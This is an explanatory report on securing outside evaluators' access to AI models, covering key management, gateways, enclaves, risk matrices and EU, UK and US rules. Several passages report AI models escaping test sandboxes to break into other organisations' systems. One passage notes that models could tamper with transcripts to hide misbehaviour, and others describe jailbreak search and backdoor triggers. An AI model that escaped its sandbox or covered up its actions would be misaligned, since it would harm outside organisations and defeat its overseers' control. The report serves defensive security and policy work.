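| Network access, as tested | Model API only; 12 outside addresses unreachable at 09:15 | Whether the model could reach the internet |
| Targets | Three machines; names checked on 14 July | Whether a target could have matched a real organisation |
| Model and safeguards | Unreleased model, cyber filters off | Whether the test matched what the developer approved |
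| Shared services | Package server B | Whether a fault found in another customer's test matters here |
| Evidence | Location of the transcript and network log | What investigators can examine |

The network entry has to come from a test, because if Irregular had copied the intended setting into its records, they would have shown that the models had no internet access. With accurate entries, Anthropic would probably also have found the January incident in its first search, which missed the incident's transcripts even though they came from runs with internet access.

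The commentary also recommends two contract terms. The first would require the evaluator to tell a customer about any serious fault in an environment the customer's tests had used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The second would let the customer ask the evaluator to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration. In August, The Record asked Irregular whether the fault had affected clients other than those already known, and the company declined to say. These terms would have given the other clients a right to an answer.

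## Technical controls on evaluation access

Developers usually negotiate access separately with each evaluator and have little shared guidance on which safeguards suit which kind of access. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues tried to provide such guidance with an access–risk matrix, a table that rates the security risks of each type of access.

### The RUSI access–risk matrix

The matrix came out of three online workshops between October and December 2025. The project drew on 39 experts, including staff from AI developers, evaluators and security companies. More specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, whose models are at stake, supported the work, though Hurel and colleagues say the views are their own.

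A high rating means that the type of access is a primary route to the harm, and that the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access helps substantially but isn't the main route. Low means that it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. The row for query access looks like this:

| Risk | Rating | How query access contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Systematic queries can supply training data for a copy |
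| Capability reconstruction (learning enough about a model to build a similar one) | Low | Probing shows what the model can do |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Prompts don't change the model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Patterns in the refusals help an attacker get round them |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Working jailbreaks and notes on dangerous abilities can spread |
| Accidental exposure | Low | A tester may disclose a weakness by mistake |
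| Credential compromise | Medium | Evaluators may leak keys or share them carelessly |
| Access persistence | Medium | Continued access allows someone to extract information gradually |

The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and known incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They rate query access among the least risky types overall and permission to change a model's internals as the most risky. Yet the METR theft and the Mythos incident both involved ordinary queries. One likely reason is that far more people hold query keys than can access a model's weights. The ratings don't account for this, or for the difference between a key to a public model and a key to a helpful-only one.

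The matrix covers closed models tested by evaluation companies or independent researchers, but not access by government regulators and law enforcement. It concentrates on harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and has no column for a model that breaks out of a test by itself, as OpenAI's models did two months after the matrix's publication.

Hurel and colleagues also list controls for most of the risks:

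| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarks, secure enclaves, environments that block exports | Session reviews, staff screening | Destruction of data after the test |
| Capability reconstruction | Endpoints limited to the agreed task | Review of query patterns | Ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning | Time limits on red-teaming | Rules for disclosing flaws |
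| Weaponisation | Different access for different evaluators | Vetting of evaluators | Deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, tools that stop data leaving | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware keys, minimum necessary permissions | Monitoring for unusual use | Security assessment before access begins |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular reviews, a checklist for ending access | Fixed end date |

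The list assigns all the technical controls to developers. That is unrealistic for stolen keys, because METR's key leaked from a server rented by one of its own researchers, where the developer couldn't have required a hardware key or any other control. The list also omits model manipulation, even though the matrix rates permission to change a model as the riskiest access.

### Following a request through the controls

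METR published a description of its controls on 17 February 2026, the month before someone stole its key. A request in a system like METR's passes through several checks, each of which would have stopped only some of the year's failures.

The researcher first signs in. METR accepts only FIDO2, a login standard that replaces the password with a hardware key or similar device. The website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the site's address, using a secret that never leaves the device. A fake login page has the wrong address, so the signature it collects won't work on the real site. FIDO2 defends well against stolen passwords and phishing, both of which attackers tried on METR in May, but it doesn't protect an API key, which works without a login.

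Most of METR's services also require an approved device. METR manages its computers centrally and limits which programs and browser extensions they can run, making it harder for malware to steal a signed-in session. These controls didn't help in March because the key was on a rented server, not a managed computer.

The researcher then connects to a private network through a VPN, an encrypted link that requires its own sign-in. The gateway accepts connections only from inside this network, so an outsider could not have reached it to exploit the LiteLLM flaw that accepted made-up credentials. The network offers much less protection against a dishonest user or malware on a user's machine, since both are already inside.

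METR's gateway checks permission for every request instead of trusting everyone on the network. If the reports about Mythos are right, a check like this could have stopped a contractor's login from being used to reach a model outside the contractor's assignment. The check works only if programmers apply it everywhere, and LiteLLM's programmers did not.

The researcher's program proves its permission with a token. A well-designed token covers one model and one test and soon expires. It might contain these invented details:

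```
{
  "run": "cyber-run-014",
  "model": "playful-panda",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T15:00:00Z",
  "budget_usd": 400
}
```

The gateway adds a signature computed from these fields and a secret that only the gateway holds. If a thief changes the model or the date, the signature no longer matches. The token does not work at the model provider, which accepts only the real key.

If the researcher's server had held a token like this in March, one of the researcher's agents could still have revealed it to the attacker, but it would have expired within the hour. However, the attacker had also installed a backdoor on the server and could have collected each new token until the run ended. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials but doesn't say by how much.

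Short-lived tokens also leave the provider's key stored in the gateway. They would not have protected the keys that customers had stored with Braintrust when it was breached. A provider can reduce this risk by accepting the key only from the gateway's internet address, which can stay the same even when the evaluator's cloud machines change. A copied key would then not work from any other address, which would probably have prevented the March theft.

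The gateway next checks the budget, and it needs to reserve a request's maximum possible cost before forwarding it, then release what is left when the request finishes. If it counts only finished requests, 500 simultaneous requests costing up to $2 each could exceed the cap by almost $1,000. The gateway's cap doesn't apply to a key used outside the gateway, so the provider needs to enforce one too. METR had no way to set a spending cap on the stolen key.

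Finally, the gateway records the request. METR sends logs from most of its systems to a central service that looks for compromised accounts and unusual access, and it escalates alerts unresolved after 12 hours. At the average rate of the March theft, 12 hours of misuse would have cost about $14,300. Spotting a stolen key requires logging the time, user, model, source address and token count, but not the text of the question. Keeping transcripts in a separate store limits what a leaked log would reveal.

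Old transcripts are worth keeping. Anthropic could check 141,006 past runs only because it had the records. The model under test must not be able to alter the transcripts. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and said developers should treat the tools that record it as critical to security. One solution is to let the harness add log entries but not change or delete them, and to keep the administrator's credentials on another machine.

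The gateway automatically rejects all of the test's tokens when the test ends. This protects against access that someone forgot to revoke, but it would not have shortened the March theft, because the stolen key belonged to an account in everyday use.

METR also tries to stop leaks in conversation. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, labels documents and chat channels accordingly, and trains new staff with mock questions. It warns that if staff deny having access to three companies' models but won't comment on a fourth, they have probably revealed which one they are testing.

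### A sample policy for a two-week test

Suppose four researchers are testing an unreleased model with its cyber filters off. A full run makes 200,000 requests and costs $4,000, like the agent evaluation in the earlier spending-cap example. The team plans an $800 trial and two full runs, for a total of $8,800. The limits below are illustrative.

| Item | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | Four researchers, plus an administrator who can grant access but not send prompts | A thief with one account can't both grant access and use it |
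| Model | One named version | Guessing another model's name achieves nothing |
| Duration | 14 days, with extensions only if both organisations agree | Nobody has to remember to end the access |
| Tokens | One hour, renewed while a scheduled run is active | Runs can last all day without a long-lived token |
| Source | The provider accepts the key only from the gateway | A copied key fails elsewhere |
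| Total spending | $11,000 | The planned cost plus 25% for repeated tests |
| Daily spending | $2,500 | Limits the loss while allowing a full run within two days |
| Speed | 150 requests a minute | About twice the average needed, but a thief would take 14 hours to use a day's budget |
| Alerts | Any request outside a scheduled run, with a response within an hour | At full speed, an hour of theft costs $180 |
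| Sandbox network | Connection to the model only, tested before each run | The model can't reach a stranger's computers |
| Records | One year in a restricted store, then deletion | Anthropic found a January incident in August, so 90 days would be too short |
| Last day | Try the old tokens and delete any fine-tuned models | Confirms that access has ended |

The daily limit would pause a full run for about ten hours. The harness would need to save each agent's progress, or the interrupted tasks would count as failures and make the model look weaker.

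Spending is also a poor measure of harm with this model. An hour of stolen access would cost only $180 but give the thief 9,000 requests to a model that doesn't filter hacking questions. The source restriction and the alerts therefore protect the public better than the spending cap. The two-week period contains only ten business days, half of the AL1 minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose.

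### Test environments hosted by developers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes ways for developers to allow deeper tests without giving away a model's weights. One is "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model's internals through an API but can't copy its weights. In another, the evaluator writes test code using a mock model, and the developer then runs that code on the real one.

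These APIs are hard to design because harmless-looking outputs can reveal weights in combination. In the earlier toy language model, an outsider who saw only the scores couldn't determine the matrix W. But an evaluator with access to the activations could also see the hidden vector h. For the fourth token, whose unknown weights are a and b, prompts A and B would give

a + 2b = 0
3a + b = 5

so a = 2 and b = −1, which are the exact weights. A model with a hidden width of 4,096 would need 4,096 independent prompts, which is few for an evaluator. An API can reduce this risk by running the evaluator's analysis on the developer's servers and returning only a summary, such as how accurately a classifier detects deception. Casper and colleagues say that someone would need to settle disputes when a developer considers a particular request too revealing.

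Developers could instead bring evaluators to their offices to work with the full model in a secure room. Evaluators could work more flexibly than through an API, and the weights would stay in the building. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site testing as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible".

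Developers have recently given some outsiders more than public access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment and saw private information about how the companies used those models.

### Secure enclaves

Hosted environments protect the developer's weights but usually expose the evaluator's questions. A secure enclave aims to protect both. It is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory with a key it creates when it starts and destroys when it stops. An administrator who inspects the machine's memory sees only encrypted data.

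This wouldn't be enough by itself, because a program inside the enclave could send the questions out. The enclave must also prove which software it is running, which is called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, using a private key derived from secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of software it trusts and sends the questions only if all the hashes match. The signed report must also include a random number the evaluator has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

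Both sides may also want to hide some of their code. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) propose letting each side conceal parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data anywhere, such as adding two lists of numbers. Both sides approve the code before it runs and decide who receives the results. The side that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

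The approach was tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, using one Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. The first test was with AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, and MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate safety benchmark. It used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, and AVERI decrypted and scored the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in a second test, which used private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

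These trials show that a developer and an evaluator can run a closed model on secret questions this way, but the evaluators still had to trust Google. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against its users, and Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and the evaluators couldn't rebuild the operating system to check that it matched its published source code. Some of Gemini's code was also proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Stealing the prompts would still have been much harder than reading them in an ordinary API log.

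*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Anthropic supplied the model, the institute's biology questions stayed secret, and the evaluation took less than two hours. Trask and colleagues report that the trial was limited to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data.

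Using enclaves with the largest models will be harder. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which would fill more than 12 H100s. The links between the H100s would also need encryption. Trask and colleagues say that enclaves slow computing by less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in their trial. They consider legal agreements and code reviews a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

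Enclaves also make misuse harder to detect, because a developer that can't see the prompts can't check them for distillation or attacks. The approved code could still count requests and enforce an agreed limit.

The table compares the main options.

| Arrangement | Who can see the weights | Who can see the questions | Who gets the results | What each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Developer | Both | Both | The evaluator trusts the developer not to keep or train on the questions |
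| Hosted access to internals | Developer, though the evaluator can analyse them indirectly | Usually both | Usually both | The developer also trusts the API not to reveal the weights |
| Secure room at the developer | Both, but the evaluator can't take a copy | Evaluator, and the developer if it monitors the room | Evaluator, and the developer if they agree | The developer trusts its visitors, and they trust its computers |
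| Copy of the weights given to the evaluator | Both | Evaluator | Evaluator | The developer trusts the evaluator's security |
| Secure enclave | Developer | Evaluator | Whoever they agree on | Both trust the chip maker, the cloud provider and the software inside |

### What limited access costs an evaluation

Developers could avoid most of these arrangements by giving evaluators only query access. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes an audit much less informative, because a finite number of answers can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose somebody has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular five-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases, so even a million test prompts would almost certainly miss the one that triggers the behavior.

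Gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output, make some searches far more efficient. Suppose an evaluator wants to find 20 tokens that make a model answer a forbidden request. Testing every possible single-token change would take two million queries. One gradient calculation can roughly rank these changes, leaving perhaps a few hundred to test. Attackers can already do this on open models. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from open models.

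Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that it doesn't have a particular fault. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might change its answers to please liberal or conservative users. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations which kind of user was writing, that would be stronger evidence against this bias than a set of balanced answers. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since a better classifier might succeed.

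*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least query access, because it lets auditors test how a system behaves in practice, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since it leaves open when auditors need more than that.

While lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim also doesn't apply to their main proposal, because a language model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which source code doesn't contain.

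The developers' concerns about security are more persuasive. Hurel and colleagues report that companies worry about loss of intellectual property, reverse engineering of their models by outsiders, and tampering. None of the known thefts from evaluators involved access to a model's internals, but this offers little reassurance because hardly any outsiders have had such access to closed models.

Charnock and colleagues suggest basing the level of access on how much the model has changed and whether its release depends on the results. AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL2 would suit a large improvement in ability. AL3 might be appropriate for a step change, or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They also note that log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because they give precise results from fewer samples. But some faults, such as hidden triggers,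 are very hard to find through queries, even if the evaluator has all the training data.

Security checks can use up much of a short test. For example, an evaluator might spend two of its five working days setting up accounts and approved devices. Developers and evaluators can avoid this by completing the checks before the agreed period starts. For now, hosted access to selected model internals seems the best compromise for most tests. It lets evaluators use many of the stronger methods while keeping the weights on the developer's servers, and it needs less new technology than enclaves do.

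### Whether the controls work

No one has published measurements of how much these controls reduce theft or leaks from evaluators. Hurel and colleagues recommend collecting data from real evaluations on which threats occur and how well the controls work, so that they can revise their ratings.

METR's controls helped it earn SOC 2 Type I certification, which is based on a standard security audit. A Type I audit checks whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed at a particular date, whereas a Type II audit also tests whether they worked over several months. The March theft shows why this difference matters, since the researcher's server bypassed most of the controls METR had described in February.

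METR found no sign that the attackers who targeted it in May obtained a key, which is somewhat encouraging. FIDO2 may well have helped, but METR hasn't said which control stopped which attempt, and the attackers might have failed for other reasons.

Evaluators could run drills to measure how quickly they notice misuse of an API key. In each drill, a colleague could use a working key with a $50 spending limit from an outside machine, without warning the people who monitor the account, and record how long they take to notice. If the monitors noticed in all of ten drills, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, because monitors with that rate would notice all ten about 5% of the time. Repeating the drills after adding a control, such as an alert for requests outside scheduled runs, would show whether the control made detection faster.

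## Government testing and security requirements

Governments influence evaluation access by testing models themselves, requiring developers to admit outside testers, and publishing security guidance. The EU has legal powers to do the first two. The UK and US institutes test models by agreement with developers. Most official security guidance is voluntary and covers APIs or AI systems in general, so evaluators have to work out how it applies to their own keys, gateways and sandboxes.

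### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. Under Article 92 of the Act, the office may evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the documents the office has already requested don't settle the question. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

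For either purpose, the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for failing to provide access. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards first.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

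The Commission seems in no hurry to use these powers. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice" and formal powers as an option when those discussions aren't enough.

### What the Commission can ask for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for these evaluations. The regulation is binding and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

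The Commission can ask for much deeper access than the API requests described in the first section allow, including access to the model's weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a simple test of refusals would not normally justify a request for the weights.

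The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which could determine whether a test is possible. An evaluation with 200,000 requests would take almost 14 days at 10 requests a minute, but about five days at 28 a minute. Developers must ensure that technical or other constraints don't materially impede the evaluation. A filter that automatically suspended the Commission's account for sending hacking prompts would probably break this rule.

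The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This prevents the developer from collecting the test questions or adjusting the model to suit them, but it can also weaken security by removing records of that access. Unlike an ordinary zero-data-retention agreement, which a provider enters voluntarily, this restriction can be legally required.

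But switching off the logs could also let a thief go unnoticed, because the Commission's experts could no longer compare the provider's records with their own gateway's log. The Commission could avoid this problem by letting the developer record the details of each request but not its text. The regulation permits this because it allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as necessary.

### Security duties for the Commission's experts

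The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must first assess whether a candidate has suitable security protocols, and the expert must maintain them throughout the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment of an expert who fails to protect confidential information. Ending the appointment would stop further access but wouldn't recover anything a thief had already copied.

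The regulation has no provisions on API keys, such as how long they should last or where an expert may keep them. The Commission could fill this gap case by case, since each decision requesting access must specify the conditions under which the developer provides it. Those conditions could require a key that expires when the test ends and works only from the expert's gateway. A standard set of conditions would be better, because officials drafting an urgent request might forget some of them.

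Independence rules may make it harder to find experts with good security. The Commission has to consider any contracts between an expert and AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Organisations that have learned to protect unreleased models usually did so while working with the companies that make them. Under the regulation, these contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can still appoint an experienced evaluator.

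An API can also carry information from the developer to the Commission. The Commission decides how the developer will share real-time or near-real-time information and for how long. Such a feed could show, for example, how often a model's filters block dangerous requests. It would also create another endpoint that both sides need to secure. The required time limit should at least prevent a forgotten connection from staying open.

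### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act also leads companies to give access to evaluators they choose themselves. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies subject to that article. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply another way. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

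AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* supports the requirement for independent evaluators because companies have so far been "grading their own homework on safety". According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, a company doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

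The second exception could weaken the rule. Outside evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, and fewer evaluators will qualify if a developer makes those protocols stricter. Suppose ten organisations have the skills to test a model, but only four can also meet the developer's security requirements at short notice. If two of those four are busy and the other two have conflicts of interest, the developer could say it had tried to find an evaluator and found none. Regulators would then have to judge whether its security requirements were reasonable.

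Evaluators who qualify should receive "adequate access". The Future of Life Institute's examples of this include logits, activations, gradients, chains of thought and the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards. The Code therefore covers evaluation interfaces, including some of the most sensitive ones.

The Code's general security terms are more flexible. Each company sets a "Security Goal" that others can use to judge whether its protections are adequate. Under the Code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. A company can use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out systemic risk. The standard can therefore rise as security improves, without new legislation, but evaluators have little guidance on whether, for example, a key that lasts 30 days is acceptable.

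### Deciding which evaluators to trust

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* argues that national authorities should certify or accredit evaluators. It points out that nuclear energy has recognised international safety guidelines, while AI evaluation has no widely accepted standard. Critics of compulsory outside testing say there aren't yet enough organisations or facilities to do it well. The paper accepts this concern but argues that waiting would let poor practices become established, and suggests starting with the most advanced models.

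The AI Office has begun work on something similar, a system for scoring evaluators, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would cover an evaluator's qualifications and its independence from the developer's management, money and operations. High scores on both wouldn't show that an evaluator can keep an API key safe, since METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, lost one.

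A separate security score would let developers rely on one official assessment instead of each carrying out their own. The score could mislead them if it measured only written policies, so it should include practical tests such as the unannounced drills described in the previous section.

The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work with a developer over an extended period and have access similar to an employee's. It plans an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists possible access to internal models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records. The published questions cover qualifications, access and the right to publish findings, but not how to secure the evaluators' accounts, though the Commission says the list isn't exhaustive.

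Embedded evaluators could work on the developer's own computers, so they wouldn't need to keep a provider key on an outside server, which would remove the weakness behind the METR theft. But an intruder who took over an embedded evaluator's account could reach far more than a model's answers. An evaluator who works at several companies would also learn each company's secrets, which may be why the AI Office asks about cooling-off periods and rotating staff.

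### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler may have seen the requests, since his firm represents AI companies in these matters.

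One set of requests covered model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, it included protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which an evaluator's employee could perhaps use to report colleagues for sharing keys.

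The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October whether the tests in which models broke into other organisations' systems had affected anyone in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had just sent both companies more questions.

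Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the reports didn't give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find its January incident. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so regulators may also need to require the monitoring and run records that would reveal them.

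It isn't clear how far the AI Act applies to these tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act contains exemptions for research, and a developer could argue that an internal test of an unreleased model qualifies. A possible answer, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, is that the company failed to properly assess the risks of its internal research.

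The Commission's argument seems reasonable, because the organisations whose systems the models broke into had no part in the research. If the exemption covered such tests, the Commission would have the least authority over the tests in which developers switch off the most safeguards. A court may eventually have to decide whether the exemption applies.

Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet used its power to demand access to a model in this case, and nobody knows how well that power would work against a company that resisted.

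### Testing by agreement in the UK and US

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. A developer can therefore decide which version of a model either body tests, when it gets access and for how long. The UK institute, for example, had only a short time to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not order Anthropic to extend it.

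Cooperation has still produced far more known testing, including the British institute's 30 assessments and its tests of OpenAI's models without cyber filters, than the EU's legal powers have. A company may share more with a tester that can't fine it, because a damaging result is less likely to become evidence in a legal case. But the company can also stop cooperating when outside testing matters most, such as when it is racing to release a risky model.

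In 2025, the US government refocused its centre's mandate on national security. According to Hurel and colleagues, the centre's work now includes looking for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. If a tester used a Chinese company's API to look for a backdoor, the company would receive the test questions and could recognise them and change the answers.

If the company has published the model's weights, the centre can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, without a key or an agreement. It should still use a sandbox without internet access, as with any downloaded model. The centre can't learn from this whether the company's hosted version behaves the same way.

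Government testers need at least as much protection for their API keys as private testers do. They may be more attractive targets, since one institute can hold findings about unreleased models from several competing companies.

### Official security guidance

Several government and standards bodies have published advice that evaluators could use. The US National Security Agency, with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. It recommends checking the identity and permissions of anyone who uses an exposed API, running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, and allowing network connections only to approved addresses. It also recommends strengthening any interface that can reach a model's weights, which would apply to hosted tools for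 examining activations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers APIs of every kind in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (SP 800-228, 2025). It advises organisations to keep an inventory of their APIs, check permissions when requests arrive and limit how many requests each user can send. The guidelines don't deal specifically with AI evaluation, but they cover software such as model gateways.

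In August 2025, NIST also proposed "control overlays" for AI. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use, such as running an AI agent or developing a model. None of the five uses in the proposal was specifically about outside evaluators. US federal agencies already have to apply controls from the catalogue, so the overlays could have more influence inside the government than outside it.

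ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline standard for AI security, requires developers that offer an API to outside customers or collaborators to apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits. "Collaborators" would naturally include evaluators. A developer that applied rate limits too rigidly could make large tests impossible, so it would need to set a separate limit for each planned test. The standard uses mandatory language, but organisations choose whether to adopt it.

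The table applies some of this advice to failures from 2026.

| Failure | Relevant advice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LiteLLM users could change the gateway's settings | NIST: check permissions when requests arrive | Would have prevented it, if the programmers had applied the check to every endpoint |
| Outsiders reportedly guessed the location of Claude Mythos | NIST: keep an inventory of APIs and check permissions | Would probably have blocked them, if the contractor's permissions were narrow enough |
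| An intruder took a key through a METR researcher's dashboard | Joint guidance: check the identity of anyone who uses an exposed API | Little, because the dashboard had a sign-in check and the check failed |
| Models left Irregular's tests through an open internet connection | Joint guidance: allow connections only to approved addresses | Would have stopped them |
| Companies copied Claude's abilities through thousands of accounts | European standard: limit the rate of requests | Would slow each account, but not a large group of accounts |

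Most of the advice in the table predates the failures, so the organisations involved mainly needed to apply it and check that it worked. A guideline requiring a connection test before every run would probably have helped Irregular more than another general recommendation to use a firewall.

The METR case is harder to cover with this kind of guidance, because the dashboard's sign-in page would have passed a checklist. Evaluators also need to test what happens when the sign-in check fails.

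### Audits and government contracts in the US

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights from theft. The law is binding, but it doesn't give any particular evaluator a right of access.

SB 53 also requires companies to report certain serious incidents. Its category for unauthorised access concerns a model's weights and applies only if someone is hurt or killed. Using a stolen API key to query a model wouldn't fall into that category, even if the key gave access to a version without safeguards, because the weights would stay on the developer's servers. A reporting rule designed for evaluation access would need to cover unauthorised queries as well.

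Government contracts can protect test material more directly. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms in their AI contracts that stop suppliers from training public or commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. The instruction, M-25-22, binds agencies and applies to suppliers through their contracts. Such a term would help an agency that tests a chatbot with confidential questions, but the agency would still need to ask where the supplier stores the questions and which other companies receive them, because the questions could still leak.

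In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, launched a shared platform for testing AI models called USAi. Some agencies can use it to compare models from several companies before deciding what to buy. With a shared platform, agencies don't have to arrange their own accounts and keys, but one security flaw could expose the tests of many agencies. The operator should therefore check permissions separately for each agency and keep their transcripts apart.
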